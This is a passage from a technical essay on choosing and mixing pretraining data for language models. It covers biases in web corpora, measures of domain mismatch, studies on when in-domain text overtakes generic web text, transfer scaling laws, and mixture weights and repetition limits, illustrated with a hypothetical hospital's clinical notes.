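In 1993 the linguist Douglas Biber defined a representative corpus as one that includes the full range of variation in a language. He estimated that a corpus matching the proportions in which people use language would be about 90 percent conversation, so he recommended sampling every type of text, including types that few people produce. The coverage bound also supports putting coverage before proportions for language models, since underrepresenting a type of text adds little mismatch but omitting it can add a great deal.

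Web corpora lack much of what people write. Common Crawl has over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. Its most frequent sites include Blogspot, Wikipedia, WordPress, eBay and the European Union's website. It has no pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media. For the same reason, it lacks medical records, company email and subscription databases, the kinds of text organizations most often want their own models for.

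Developers then filter the crawl, which changes the mixture again. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that C4 has about 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes C4 as heavily skewed towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, with most documents published after 2011. C4 would therefore be much more useful for training a model of patent applications than a model of nineteenth-century letters.

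*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that each step in building a web corpus favours people who already dominate public discussion. Younger people and those in rich countries write more of the internet. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey, 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that 8.8 to 15 percent were women or girls. Crawlers follow links, so they are less likely to reach blogs that few pages link to, such as those where some older people discuss age discrimination. The developers of C4, a web corpus, also discarded every page with a word from a list of about 400, mostly about sex. Bender and colleagues say this must have removed pages from websites built by and for gay and transgender people.

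These figures describe who takes part in the websites, so conclusions about the content of the corpora are partly inferred. Bender and colleagues say that nobody had measured what else the filter for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, removed. Later researchers have counted text directly for some groups. *Data Caricatures* (2025) looked for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in 12 open pretraining corpora. In some, as few as 0.007 percent of documents contained any. In a corpus of C4's size, that share would be about 26,000 documents and 11 million tokens.

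By the coverage bound, a share of 0.007 percent would limit the mismatch to 9.6 nats per document if the documents were genuine examples. But human judges and automated tests found that a significant number were not typical of natural use, and some read as if non-native speakers had written them. Such documents belong to T′, so a model trained on them has an additional mismatch from the difference between the imitations and genuine documents. Counting documents that are about a domain or superficially resemble it therefore overstates its coverage.

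A very large corpus can still contain little text in a particular language. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, the multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. The Javanese text would fill about six books. Text in such languages is also much noisier than the English. Even if all the Javanese text were good, the coverage bound would limit the mismatch to about 15 nats per document, but six books are too little to learn a language from, so nearly all of a model's error on Javanese would be estimation error.

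### Measuring the mismatch

Developers cannot compute KL(T ‖ D) because they do not know the true probability of any document, so they use measures that compare a sample of the domain with a sample of the generic corpus.

The simplest measures compare the frequencies of n-grams, which are runs of one, two or three tokens, usually with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the mean of the KL divergences of the two sets of frequencies from their average. It ranges from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 bit for samples with no n-gram in common. In the "patient denies" example, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, it is 0.15 bits. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when an n-gram never occurs in the generic sample, which is convenient but means it understates missing coverage.

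MAUVE, a measure from 2021, compares meaning as well as wording. A language model, usually GPT-2 Large, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar passages. MAUVE then measures how much the two corpora's embeddings overlap, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. In a classifier two-sample test, developers train a small classifier to tell domain passages from generic ones. It scores 0.5 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

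These measures work well when corpora differ only in the proportions of each kind of text. In 2026, researchers trained small models to translate English into Japanese and varied the share of ordinary Japanese text in the pretraining corpus from 0 to 10 percent. They calculated n-gram divergence for single tokens, pairs and triples, along with MAUVE and the classifier test. All five measures correlated strongly (above 0.85 in absolute value) with the benefit of including translation examples in pretraining. That benefit shrinks as the generic corpus gets closer to the domain.

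The measures did much worse when the researchers compared different domains. They measured how far collections of chemistry texts, written music and mathematical proofs were from Dolma, an open corpus of web pages, books, code and papers. The measures disagreed about which of the three was closest. Chemistry was closest and music furthest when judged by the benefit of including the domain in pretraining, but the classifier test put music closest. The test's correlation with the benefit was −0.98, compared with +0.90 in the Japanese experiment. The researchers suggest that the embeddings were misleading because the music notation uses ordinary keyboard characters, which made it look like web text. The classifier's score was 0.988 for music and higher for the other two domains. At that level it can tell nearly every passage apart, so the remaining differences carry little information.

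The only measure that ranked the three domains correctly was the loss on held-out domain text of a model pretrained on Dolma alone and then fine-tuned on the domain. Three domains are few, and a random ranking would be correct one time in six. But the result fits with earlier work on benchmarks. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) compared two generic corpora, C4 and the Pile, with the texts of many benchmarks. Similarity correlated with better performance on multilingual benchmarks, but on the others, the similarity measures correlated neither with accuracy nor with one another.

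The coverage bound suggests one reason. Measures that compare samples as a whole respond mainly to differences in proportions, which do a model little harm, and can miss whether the domain occurs in the corpus at all. The 2026 researchers calculated MAUVE from 5,000 passages of each text. If one passage in 10,000 of the generic corpus came from the domain, a sample of that size would contain an average of 0.5 in-domain passages. A corpus with a billion in-domain tokens would then score almost the same as one with none, although the first is far more useful for training.

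Loss on held-out text avoids this problem because it depends on what the model learned from the whole corpus. However, it also includes the entropy of the domain. Legal boilerplate is easier to predict than poetry, so a model may have a lower loss on boilerplate even if its training corpus had more poetry. The loss therefore ranks domains by their distance from a corpus only when their entropies are similar. Entropy cancels out when a developer compares two corpora for a single domain. The hospital group can pretrain one copy of a small network on a sample of each candidate web corpus, fine-tune both copies on some of its notes, and compare their losses on held-out notes. The samples must be large enough to include the rare clinical pages that distinguish one corpus from the other.

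## At what size does in-domain text overtake generic text in experiments?

The crossover size depends on how the developer uses the generic corpus. A model trained only on web text is fairly easy to beat, and in one large experiment at Apple, training on a few hundred million tokens of medical articles was enough. A model trained on web text and then fine-tuned on the in-domain text is much harder to beat. In the same experiment, in-domain training alone needed billions of tokens to match it.

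### PubMed Central, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia

In *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*, Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on three parts of the Pile: medical articles from PubMed Central, programming questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and Wikipedia. The in-domain corpus ranged from 14 million tokens to all the text the Pile has for that domain, which is 26.7 billion tokens for PubMed Central, 10.3 billion for Stack Exchange and 4.7 billion for Wikipedia.

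The researchers trained some models only on the in-domain text. They trained others on the web corpus RedPajama-v2 and then fine-tuned them on the in-domain text. Every model trained on 120 billion tokens, counting repeats, and the researchers used validation data to choose what share of those tokens to use for fine-tuning. The best share was 3 percent with 14 million in-domain tokens and 100 percent with 26.7 billion.

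| Domain | In-domain tokens | Perplexity, in-domain only | Perplexity, web then fine-tuned | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 14 million | 25.73 | 6.34 | 1.40 |
| | 100 million | 10.09 | 5.98 | 0.52 |
| | 500 million | 6.64 | 5.38 | 0.21 |
| | 2.5 billion | 5.08 | 4.79 | 0.06 |
| | 7.5 billion | 4.47 | 4.47 | 0 |
| | 26.7 billion | 4.20 | 4.20 | 0 |
| Stack Exchange | 15 million | 23.93 | 8.41 | 1.05 |
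| | 133 million | 9.60 | 6.66 | 0.37 |
| | 1.2 billion | 5.79 | 5.35 | 0.08 |
| | 10.3 billion | 4.35 | 4.35 | 0 |
| Wikipedia | 14 million | 57.13 | 8.53 | 1.90 |
| | 93 million | 18.22 | 7.99 | 0.82 |
| | 668 million | 9.97 | 7.41 | 0.30 |
| | 4.7 billion | 6.76 | 6.43 | 0.05 |

Grangier and colleagues conclude that pretraining is necessary below about 7 billion tokens, but the gap between models trained with and without it shrinks well before that point. On PubMed, the in-domain model's perplexity was 300 percent higher than the fine-tuned model's at 14 million tokens and 6 percent higher at 2.5 billion. On Stack Exchange, the two models reached equal perplexity somewhere between 1.2 and 10.3 billion tokens. On Wikipedia, the in-domain model's perplexity was still 5 percent higher when it was trained on the whole encyclopedia, which has only 4.7 billion tokens.

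The two perplexity columns can meet but should not cross, because the fine-tuning share could go up to 100 percent, which leaves no pretraining and makes the two procedures produce the same model. This happened at 26.7 billion PubMed tokens, and it probably explains the exact ties at 7.5 and 10.3 billion as well. A tie therefore means that ordinary web text no longer helped, given a fixed training budget. Better-chosen web text still helped a little. Resampling the web corpus to resemble medical articles lowered the perplexity of the model fine-tuned on 7.5 billion tokens from 4.47 to 4.44.

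Without fine-tuning, the crossover comes much earlier. One resampling method gave a perplexity of 7.44 on PubMed Central, and the researchers report that ordinary web text did worse than every resampling method. By interpolation from the table, the in-domain model reached 7.44 at about 320 million tokens, so it overtook the model trained on ordinary web text at or below roughly that size. That is less than a tenth of the size at which pretraining stopped helping.

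The hospital group's 300 million tokens of notes are close to this figure. If the notes behaved like PubMed articles, training on them alone would give a perplexity of about 7.6, roughly the same as the web-trained model, and fine-tuning the web-trained model on them would give about 5.6. Web pretraining would probably help the group somewhat less than this estimate suggests, because its notes, unlike PubMed Central's articles, are not public.

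The constants fitted to C4 predict larger drops in loss than the table shows. They predict that an in-domain model's loss falls by 1.9 between 100 million and 26.7 billion tokens, but on PubMed Central it fell by 0.88. On Stack Exchange, between 133 million and 10.3 billion tokens, the predicted drop is 1.58 and the measured drop is 0.79. If estimation error is half as large as the C4 constants imply, the crossover comes at about 1 billion tokens for an excess loss of 0.5 and 7 billion for 0.25. Part of the gap between prediction and measurement comes from repetition, since a budget of 120 billion tokens allows 16 passes over 7.5 billion tokens and many more over the smaller corpora.

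### How many in-domain tokens is pretraining worth?

The same results can be used to estimate how much in-domain text pretraining replaces. A model pretrained on the web and fine-tuned on 14 million PubMed tokens had a perplexity of 6.34. A model without pretraining would have needed about 660 million PubMed tokens to match it, or 47 times as many. The table below gives this multiplier for each domain. The figures are rough because they again rely on interpolation.

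| In-domain tokens | PubMed Central | Stack Exchange | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 15 million | 47 | 16 | 104 |
| 93 to 133 million | 9 | 5 | 22 |
| 0.5 to 1.2 billion | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.4 |

OpenAI researchers put this kind of exchange rate into a formula in 2021. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models of many sizes on Python code from GitHub, some from scratch and some after pretraining on 24 billion characters of English text. For each pretrained model they worked out how much additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. As long as Python was scarce, this amount followed a power law:

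additional Python = 19,000 × (Python characters)^0.18 × (parameters)^0.38

For a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 56 million characters of Python (14 million tokens at four characters each), the formula's data factor is about 24.8 and its model-size factor is about 2,900. By the formula, pretraining on English was worth 1.37 billion characters of Python, about 24 times what the developer had. That multiplier lies between those for Stack Exchange and PubMed Central at the same dataset size.

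The constants come from models that are small by today's standards, and the fit is loose. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, Hernandez and colleagues read a multiplier of about 1,000 off the measured curves, while the formula gives 475. The shape of the law has held up better. It implies that the multiplier falls about fivefold when the in-domain corpus grows from 14 million to 100 million tokens. Over that range, PubMed Central's multiplier fell from 47 to 9 and Wikipedia's from 104 to 22, though Stack Exchange's fell more slowly.

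Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, looked at the amount of pretraining, which the 2021 formula leaves out. He took 15 checkpoints that the developers of Pythia, an open family of models, had saved while training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Pile. He fine-tuned them on five datasets in 750 runs and fitted

loss = (A/p^α + G)/f^β + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps and f the size of the fine-tuning set. As p grows, the term with A vanishes, and what remains above the entropy E is G/f^β. Barnett calls G the transfer gap, and it plays the part of distribution mismatch.

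| Dataset | Transfer gap G | Fine-tuning exponent β | Entropy E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from an invented universe | 2.57 | 0.123 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.37 |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 0.159 | 1.37 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.228 | 2.68 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 |

The invented biographies have the largest gap, as expected, because their facts appear nowhere else. With β at 0.123, halving the remaining gap would take about 280 times as much fine-tuning data. The small gap for the cat genome is misleading. Barnett attributes it to the genome's high entropy, because a sequence with little learnable structure leaves little for a pretrained model to gain from fine-tuning. The Enron emails were in the Pile, yet their gap is larger than that of mathematics papers published after the Pile was built. G is therefore an unreliable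 measure of how far a domain is from the pretraining corpus.

The study's fine-tuning sets were also tiny. Barnett gives their size as 10 to 1,100 tokens in one place but refers to data points in others. Even if each data point is a passage of 256 tokens, the model's context length in these runs, the largest set had fewer than 300,000 tokens. Extrapolating from sets this small to a corpus of hundreds of millions of tokens would be unwise.

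Neither formula can produce a crossover. In the 2021 law, pretraining is always equivalent to a positive amount of additional Python, and in Barnett's, more pretraining always lowers the loss. The formulas describe how much pretraining helps when it does help, so a developer with billions of in-domain tokens needs direct comparisons like Apple's to find out whether it helps.

*ATLAS* (2025), a study of multilingual models, extends the idea to many sources at once. It counts tokens of the target language in full and adds tokens of other languages, multiplied by fitted transfer weights. Up to three related languages get their own weights, and the rest share one. Another parameter accounts for repeated data.

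### When a small specialised corpus was enough

Some studies have found that far smaller corpora suffice. They measured something other than loss.

In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) trained BERT models from scratch on seven small text collections. BERT is an older model design that learns by filling in masked words. The collections ranged from 56,000 words of short questions (the TREC dataset) to 100 million words of online comments, including 1.8 million words of medical abstracts and 18 million words of film reviews. They compared these models with the original BERT, which was trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia.

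They then tested what the models had learned, without training them further. They trained a simple classifier on 100 to 1,000 labelled examples to predict labels, such as whether a review was positive, from the models' sentence embeddings. The small specialised model usually did about as well as the general one when its corpus came from the same domain as the task and it trained for enough steps. The exception was TREC, whose corpus was too small.

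Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni conclude that relevance may matter more than size. Their evidence supports this for classification. A model needs to learn only a little about film reviews to tell positive ones from negative ones, and it can learn that from a few million words. Cross-entropy loss also depends on how well the model predicts actors' names, rare words and spelling, which take far more text to learn. Their results also agree with Apple's in that, when corpus and task matched, the largest improvements came from starting with the general BERT and continuing pretraining on the specialised corpus.

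Continued pretraining sometimes made the general model worse when the specialised corpus came from a different domain than the task. The gain from continued pretraining depended on how many of the task's word sequences also occurred in the specialised corpus. The rank correlation between this overlap and the gain in classification was 0.74 across all tasks.

An older study of French language models is sometimes useful as a lower bound on corpus size. In *On the importance of pre-training data volume for compact language models*, Micheli, d'Hoffschmidt and Fleuret (2020) pretrained 17-million-parameter models on 10 megabytes to 4 gigabytes of French web text, then fine-tuned each on 50,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. They scored the models by F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, with a maximum of 100.

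| Pretraining text | Perplexity on web text (masked words) | F1 on questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 17.8 |
| 10 MB | 45.2 | 58.2 |
| 100 MB | 14.2 | 68.5 |
| 500 MB | 12.8 | 69.5 |
| 1 GB | 12.6 | 69.4 |
| 2 GB | 12.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 GB | 12.5 | 69.8 |

Beyond 100 megabytes, perhaps 25 million tokens, more text hardly raised the score. The pretraining text was generic, so the study does not measure a crossover, but it does show how little text a very small model can use. Larger French models scored 88 and 92 on the same questions, so the small network and its training budget, rather than the task, limited the score to 70. Micheli and colleagues also tried more masked-word training on the 10 megabytes of Wikipedia passages that go with the questions. This added 4 points for the model pretrained on only 10 megabytes and less than 1 point for the others.

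Accuracy can also improve more slowly than loss with in-domain text. Grangier and colleagues fine-tuned their web-trained model on multiple-choice exam questions, using about 80,000 to 2 million tokens per exam. Accuracy rose from 30.0 to 31.0 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and did not rise on the easier of two science exams. The training lowers the loss on the text of questions and answers, whereas accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer gets the highest score. A developer who cares about a task therefore has to find the crossover on that task, which is likely to come at a larger or smaller size than the crossover in loss.

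### Model size

Larger models need more in-domain text before they can do without generic text. In the 2021 law, pretraining is equivalent to 2.4 times as much additional Python for a model ten times larger. The experiments found a crossover only for the smallest models. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained on English and then fine-tuned on Python. Hernandez and colleagues called this effect ossification, the idea being that pretraining had set the parameters in a way that later training could not undo. They had not tuned the training settings for fine-tuning, so better settings might have removed the effect.

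A more recent Apple study, *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026), covers models of practical size. It divided a web corpus into 16 domains of similar size by grouping pages with similar content, then compared one model trained on the whole corpus with 16 specialised models trained on the same total number of tokens. With 360 billion tokens and no generic phase, each specialised model trained on 22.5 billion tokens from its own domain. The general model trained on about the same 22.5 billion tokens, plus those from the other 15 domains.

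At 1.3 billion parameters, specialised models trained without a generic phase did much worse than the general model at 120, 240 and 360 billion tokens. At 125 million parameters, specialising from the start worked better than including a generic phase. The small network lacked the capacity to model the whole web, so text from other domains competed for its parameters. The larger network had enough capacity, and what it learned from other domains carried over.

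Seto and colleagues built this into a formula for the loss, with a penalty for generic training that shrinks as the model grows and as it sees more tokens from its domain. With unlimited data, a small general model would still have a higher loss on the domain than a small specialist, but for a large enough model the difference would nearly vanish. For the hospital group, a larger network has more estimation error on the notes and less mismatch from the web corpus, so the group would need more notes before training on them beat training on the web corpus.

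The formula gives an estimate of how much generic training a model needs before specialising becomes worthwhile. The amount rises with model size, roughly in proportion for small models. At 1.3 billion parameters, about 40 billion tokens of shared training were enough for the specialised models to match the general one.

### Distance from web text

The three domains in the first Apple experiment differ in how much they gain from web text. With about 14 million in-domain tokens, the fine-tuned Stack Exchange model had a loss 0.66 above the best Stack Exchange model in the experiment. The figure was 0.41 for PubMed Central and 0.28 for Wikipedia. The multipliers run the opposite way, at 16, 47 and 104. Programming answers are full of code and error messages, which are a small part of the web, whereas an encyclopedia covers much the same subjects as web pages do. Wikipedia is also hard to learn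 from a small sample because its articles have so little in common. (The comparison flatters Wikipedia somewhat, since its best model had the smallest corpus.)

The source corpus can also be made more similar to the target. Hernandez and colleagues pretrained a second set of models on an equal mixture of English and code in languages other than Python. For the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and 56 million characters of Python, their constants imply that pretraining on the mixture is equivalent to 3.4 billion characters of additional Python, 2.5 times as much as pretraining on English alone. The hospital group could expect a similar benefit from a generic corpus with more published medical text, but it would need a test to find out how large.

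### Compute budget

In the PubMed Central experiment, the web text used for generic pretraining counted toward the 120 billion tokens that a model could train on. Most developers can instead download a model that someone else has already pretrained. According to Seto and colleagues, many of the best open models, even those with fewer than 7 billion parameters, have trained on 4 to 30 trillion tokens, which is 33 to 250 times the limit in the Apple experiment. Starting from such a model would very likely put the crossover beyond 7 billion PubMed tokens, although Seto and colleagues also cite work showing that too much pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune.

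Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. For a model with 126 million parameters, Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues allowed up to 530 hours on one graphics processor for pretraining and at most half an hour for fine-tuning on 64 million tokens. Training from scratch also starts from a much higher perplexity. In *The Word and the Way*, a German medical model that continued from a pretrained one had a perplexity of 12.64 before its first step, while the two models trained from scratch began above 56,000.

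In-domain text can catch up quickly when the generic corpus is small. In *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026) trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on educational web pages and then fine-tuned it on 2.1 to 67 million tokens of Python. When the web corpus stayed fixed at 14.7 million tokens, fine-tuning had the lower loss for small amounts of Python, and training on Python alone gradually closed the gap. When the web corpus grew along with the Python corpus, up to about 1.1 billion tokens, fine-tuning kept a clearer advantage.

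That advantage was largest when the models passed over the Python only once. It shrank when they made several passes, with the number chosen to give the best validation loss, because repetition let the from-scratch models learn more from the same tokens. A comparison limited to one pass will therefore tend to put the crossover at a larger size than one that trains both models until they stop improving.

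Shabanzadeh and colleagues' theory for linear regression, like that of Wu and colleagues, assumes that the same weights are best for both corpora. If the source data vary much more widely than the target data, fine-tuning can reduce the error at a faster rate than training on either corpus alone. This holds only while the source sample is smaller than the target sample and grows more slowly. Once the source sample is as large as the target sample, training on the source alone achieves the best possible rate. Web corpora are thousands of times larger than most in-domain corpora, so by this theory in-domain text would add little to them. The PubMed results contradict that: fine-tuning on 2.5 billion tokens instead of 14 million lowered the perplexity from 6.34 to 4.79. In-domain text also corrects the distribution mismatch, which the theory leaves out.

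## What share of training should go to scarce in-domain text?

A developer can mix the two corpora from the start instead of training on one and then the other. The mixture weight is the fraction of training tokens that come from the in-domain corpus. If the hospital group pooled its 300 million tokens of notes with 10 trillion tokens of web text, the weight would be 0.003 percent, and the notes would hardly affect the model. A weight of 50 percent in a run of 100 billion tokens would repeat the notes about 167 times, and the model would memorize many of them, so the best weight lies somewhere in between.

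### A bound for mixed training

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out the best weight for classifiers. One of their examples is a spam filter for a new user who has marked only a few messages, when the developer also has a large collection that other users have marked. The filter learns by minimizing a weighted average of its errors on the two sets. Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on its error for the new user. Without the terms that stay constant, the limit is

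2 √( d (w²/n + (1 − w)²/m) ) + 2 (1 − w) A

Here w is the weight on the n target examples, m is the number of source examples, and d measures the complexity of the classifier family. For a linear classifier, d is one more than the number of input features. The square-root term is the estimation error, which is smallest when every example has equal weight. The other term is the distribution mismatch, which shrinks as w increases.

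The mismatch A has two parts. The first is how much the source and target domains differ in how often their inputs fall where classifiers in the family disagree. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled text by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. The second is the lowest combined error that a single classifier in the family can reach on both domains, which is large if the same input needs different labels in each.

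For a test on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues used d = 1,601 and A = 0.715. With 100,000 source examples, their formula for the best weight gives these values:

| Target examples | Share of all examples | Best weight on target examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 8% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 3% | 64% |
| 3,130 or more | 3% or more | 100% |

The threshold is d/A², and above it the limit is lowest when training ignores the source data, even if there is an infinite amount.

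The task was to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing as the target and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as the sources. As the formula predicts, the best weight on clothing reviews rose with their number, and more distant products gave higher errors. The formula was useful only for predicting these trends, not the size of the error, because for books and DVDs its mismatch term alone was above one half, the error of random guessing.

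### The best weight in the mean-estimation example

Jain and colleagues also weight the two datasets, and the example of estimating d unknown numbers then has an exact answer. With a weight of g on the generic data,

error = g² (Δ² + d/m) + (1 − g)² d/n

and the best weight is

g = (d/n) / (Δ² + d/m + d/n)

The numerator is the error from in-domain data alone, and the denominator adds the error from generic data alone. So the source with the smaller error gets the larger weight. With the same numbers as before (d = 1,000, Δ² = 0.05 and a million generic examples), the results are:

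| In-domain examples | Lowest error from one corpus or the unweighted pool | Best weight on generic data | Error at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.66 | 0.034 |
| 19,600 | 0.049 | 0.50 | 0.026 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.008 |

The error in the last column is what n + 19,600 in-domain examples would give. With the right weight, then, the generic corpus reduces error as much as adding 19,600 in-domain examples, its crossover size, however many the developer already has. This helps a developer with 10,000 examples a great deal and one with 10 million hardly at all. The best weight per example does not depend on n either, and in every row one in-domain example should count as much as 51 generic ones.

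In this example, generic data always help a little, whereas in the bound they become useless after 3,130 target examples. The results differ because the mismatch grows in proportion to the weight on generic data in the bound, but with the square of that weight in the mean-estimation example. In the example, a weight of 0.01 adds only a ten-thousandth of the full mismatch but reduces the estimation error by 2 percent. The bound is also only an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may be lowest with some generic data even when the bound is lowest with none.

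Cross-entropy loss behaves like squared error in this respect, so a small amount of ill-matched text does little harm. In the earlier example, "denies" follows "patient" half the time in hospital notes and one time in ten on the web. If a tenth of the occurrences of "patient" in training come from the web, a model that cannot tell the two kinds of text apart learns a probability of 0.46, and its extra loss on the notes is 0.003. If a fifth come from the web, the extra loss is 0.013, and if all of them do, it is 0.51.

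### Why even unrelated data can help

The best weight on generic data in the formula is never zero, however large Δ² is. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox. In the 1950s, the statistician Charles Stein found that when there are three or more unknown numbers to estimate, moving all the raw averages towards a fixed point by the right amount lowers the expected total error. Any fixed point works, including the average of unrelated data.

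This works because noise moves a set of averages away from their true values in a random direction. With many averages, nearly every such move also takes the set farther from any other fixed point, so a small step back towards that point undoes some of the noise.

The developer can also use the data to work out the size of the step. In the example with 10,000 in-domain examples, the squared distance between the in-domain and generic averages is about 0.151, of which 0.1 is noise in the in-domain average. The ratio, 0.66, is the best weight for the generic average. With 1,000 unknown numbers, the measured squared distance is typically within about 4 percent of its expected value, so the developer does not need to know Δ². With only one or two unknown numbers, the measurement is too noisy to set the weight this way.

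Unrelated generic data can reduce error only slightly, but a badly chosen weight can increase it far more. If Δ² were 5 instead of 0.05, the best weight on generic data with 10,000 in-domain examples would be 0.02, and the error would fall from 0.100 to 0.098. The generic corpus would help only as much as 200 more in-domain examples. A weight of 0.66 would raise the error to about 2.2, or 22 times the error without generic data.

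Jain and colleagues tested weighting on the earlier task of judging the sentiment of film reviews. They represented each review as 884 numbers and trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on these. The in-domain data were up to 25,000 IMDB reviews, and the generic data were either Rotten Tomatoes reviews or 20,000 book reviews from Goodreads. With Rotten Tomatoes, training on both datasets with a well-chosen weight gave a lower error than training on either alone. At the best weight, adding data of either kind always reduced the error.

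They chose the weight by testing several values on held-out IMDB reviews. They also fitted a formula that predicts the best weight from two learning curves, one from training on each dataset alone. Its predictions matched most of their experiments, which included image recognition and cancer survival. The formula assumes that both curves fall at the same rate, which was often only roughly true.

These experiments fitted small models to fixed datasets, where giving an example a weight of 51 has the same effect as including it 51 times. A language model learns in small steps, and developers normally raise the weight of in-domain text by repeating it more often. A large network that trains on the same document many times starts to memorize it, which the formulas above don't account for.

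### How many passes a model tolerates

For a language model, the mixture weight h fixes the repetition factor r, the number of passes over the in-domain corpus:

r = h × total training tokens / in-domain tokens

Until recently, most advice on r came from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, published in 2023. That study trained about 400 models on parts of C4, with no second corpus, and compared repeated text with new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a validation loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. After p passes over U tokens, the fitted amount of new text that would be equally useful is

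U × (1 + 15 (1 − e^(−(p − 1)/15)))

Four passes over the same text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. Many developers treated four passes as the limit.

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple (2026) instead studied mixtures. They trained more than 2,000 language models with 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, the scarce corpus was 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German web text, and English web text, which never repeated, filled the rest of the mixture. They tried 19 to 27 mixture weights for each combination of model and corpus size, and usually trained for about 100 tokens per parameter. They repeated the experiment with French, Swahili and mathematical web pages.

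The best number of passes over the scarce text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. With 50 million German tokens, the best mixture weight was 9.5 percent for the smallest model and 1.9 percent for one with 539 million parameters. Both weights come to about 20 passes, because the larger model trained on five times as many tokens. A developer can therefore choose the number of passes and calculate the weight from it.

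If the weight was too high, the loss on held-out German text fell and then rose sharply as the model overfitted. A given model began to overfit after about the same number of passes over the German text, regardless of the weight, corpus size and training length. Larger models overfitted sooner, but they were still the better choice because their lowest loss was lower. With unlimited German text, mixing in English did not lower the loss on German, which agrees with the PubMed Central result that web text stopped helping at 7.5 billion in-domain tokens.

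Sedova and colleagues contrast their 15 to 20 passes with the earlier four, but 15 to 20 is the number of passes that gives the lowest loss, while four is the number for which repeated text is almost as good as new text. For a single corpus of 100 million tokens, the 2023 study found the lowest loss at around 20 to 60 passes, using models 20 to 60 times larger than the best one-pass model. So a model can also benefit from many passes over a single corpus, and mixing raises the limit by less than a comparison of these two numbers would imply.

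Generic text mainly lets the developer train for longer without further repetition. With a budget of 14.3 billion tokens, a 143-million-parameter model trained only on 50 million German tokens would pass over them 286 times. In a mixture, about 20 passes use up 7 percent of the budget, and new English text fills the rest. Sedova and colleagues attribute the higher tolerance for repetition to this steady supply of new text, which acts as a regularizer, keeping the model from fitting the random features of its sample. The spacing between repetitions may be part of the reason. At a weight of 4.5 percent, the model trains on about 6.7 billion tokens between two readings of the same hospital note, compared with 300 million if it trains on the notes alone.

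### A formula for the best weight

To predict the best weight without a search, Sedova and colleagues convert the whole mixture into an effective number of tokens. If the in-domain corpus has I tokens and the run has S tokens in total,

in-domain part = I × (1 + r₁ (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

effective tokens = (1 − h) S + τ × in-domain part

loss = E + A/(effective tokens)^α + γh

The in-domain part has the same form as the 2023 formula. The constant r₁ determines how quickly repetition loses its value, and the in-domain part can never exceed (1 + r₁) × I. In the next line, (1 − h) S counts the generic tokens, which are all new, and τ is the value of an in-domain token relative to a generic one. In the last line, E is the loss that no amount of data removes, A/(effective tokens)^α is a power law like Chinchilla's, and γh is a penalty that grows with the mixture weight. E, A, α, r₁, τ and γ are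 constants fitted separately for each domain and model size. A version for several model sizes adds the usual approximation error and makes the data term larger for larger models, because they overfit faster.

If the penalty is small, the effective number of tokens is highest when another in-domain token adds as much as another generic one, which happens at

r = 1 + r₁ ln τ

The best number of passes then depends only on how fast repetition loses its value and how much better in-domain text is to begin with. To see what this means for the hospital group, assume that r₁ is 5 and τ is 20, values chosen only to illustrate the calculation. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the formula gives:

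| Mixture weight | Passes over the notes | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1 | 106 billion |
| 1.2% | 4 | 118 billion |
| 4.5% | 15 | 130 billion |
| 9% | 30 | 127 billion |
| 30% | 100 | 106 billion |

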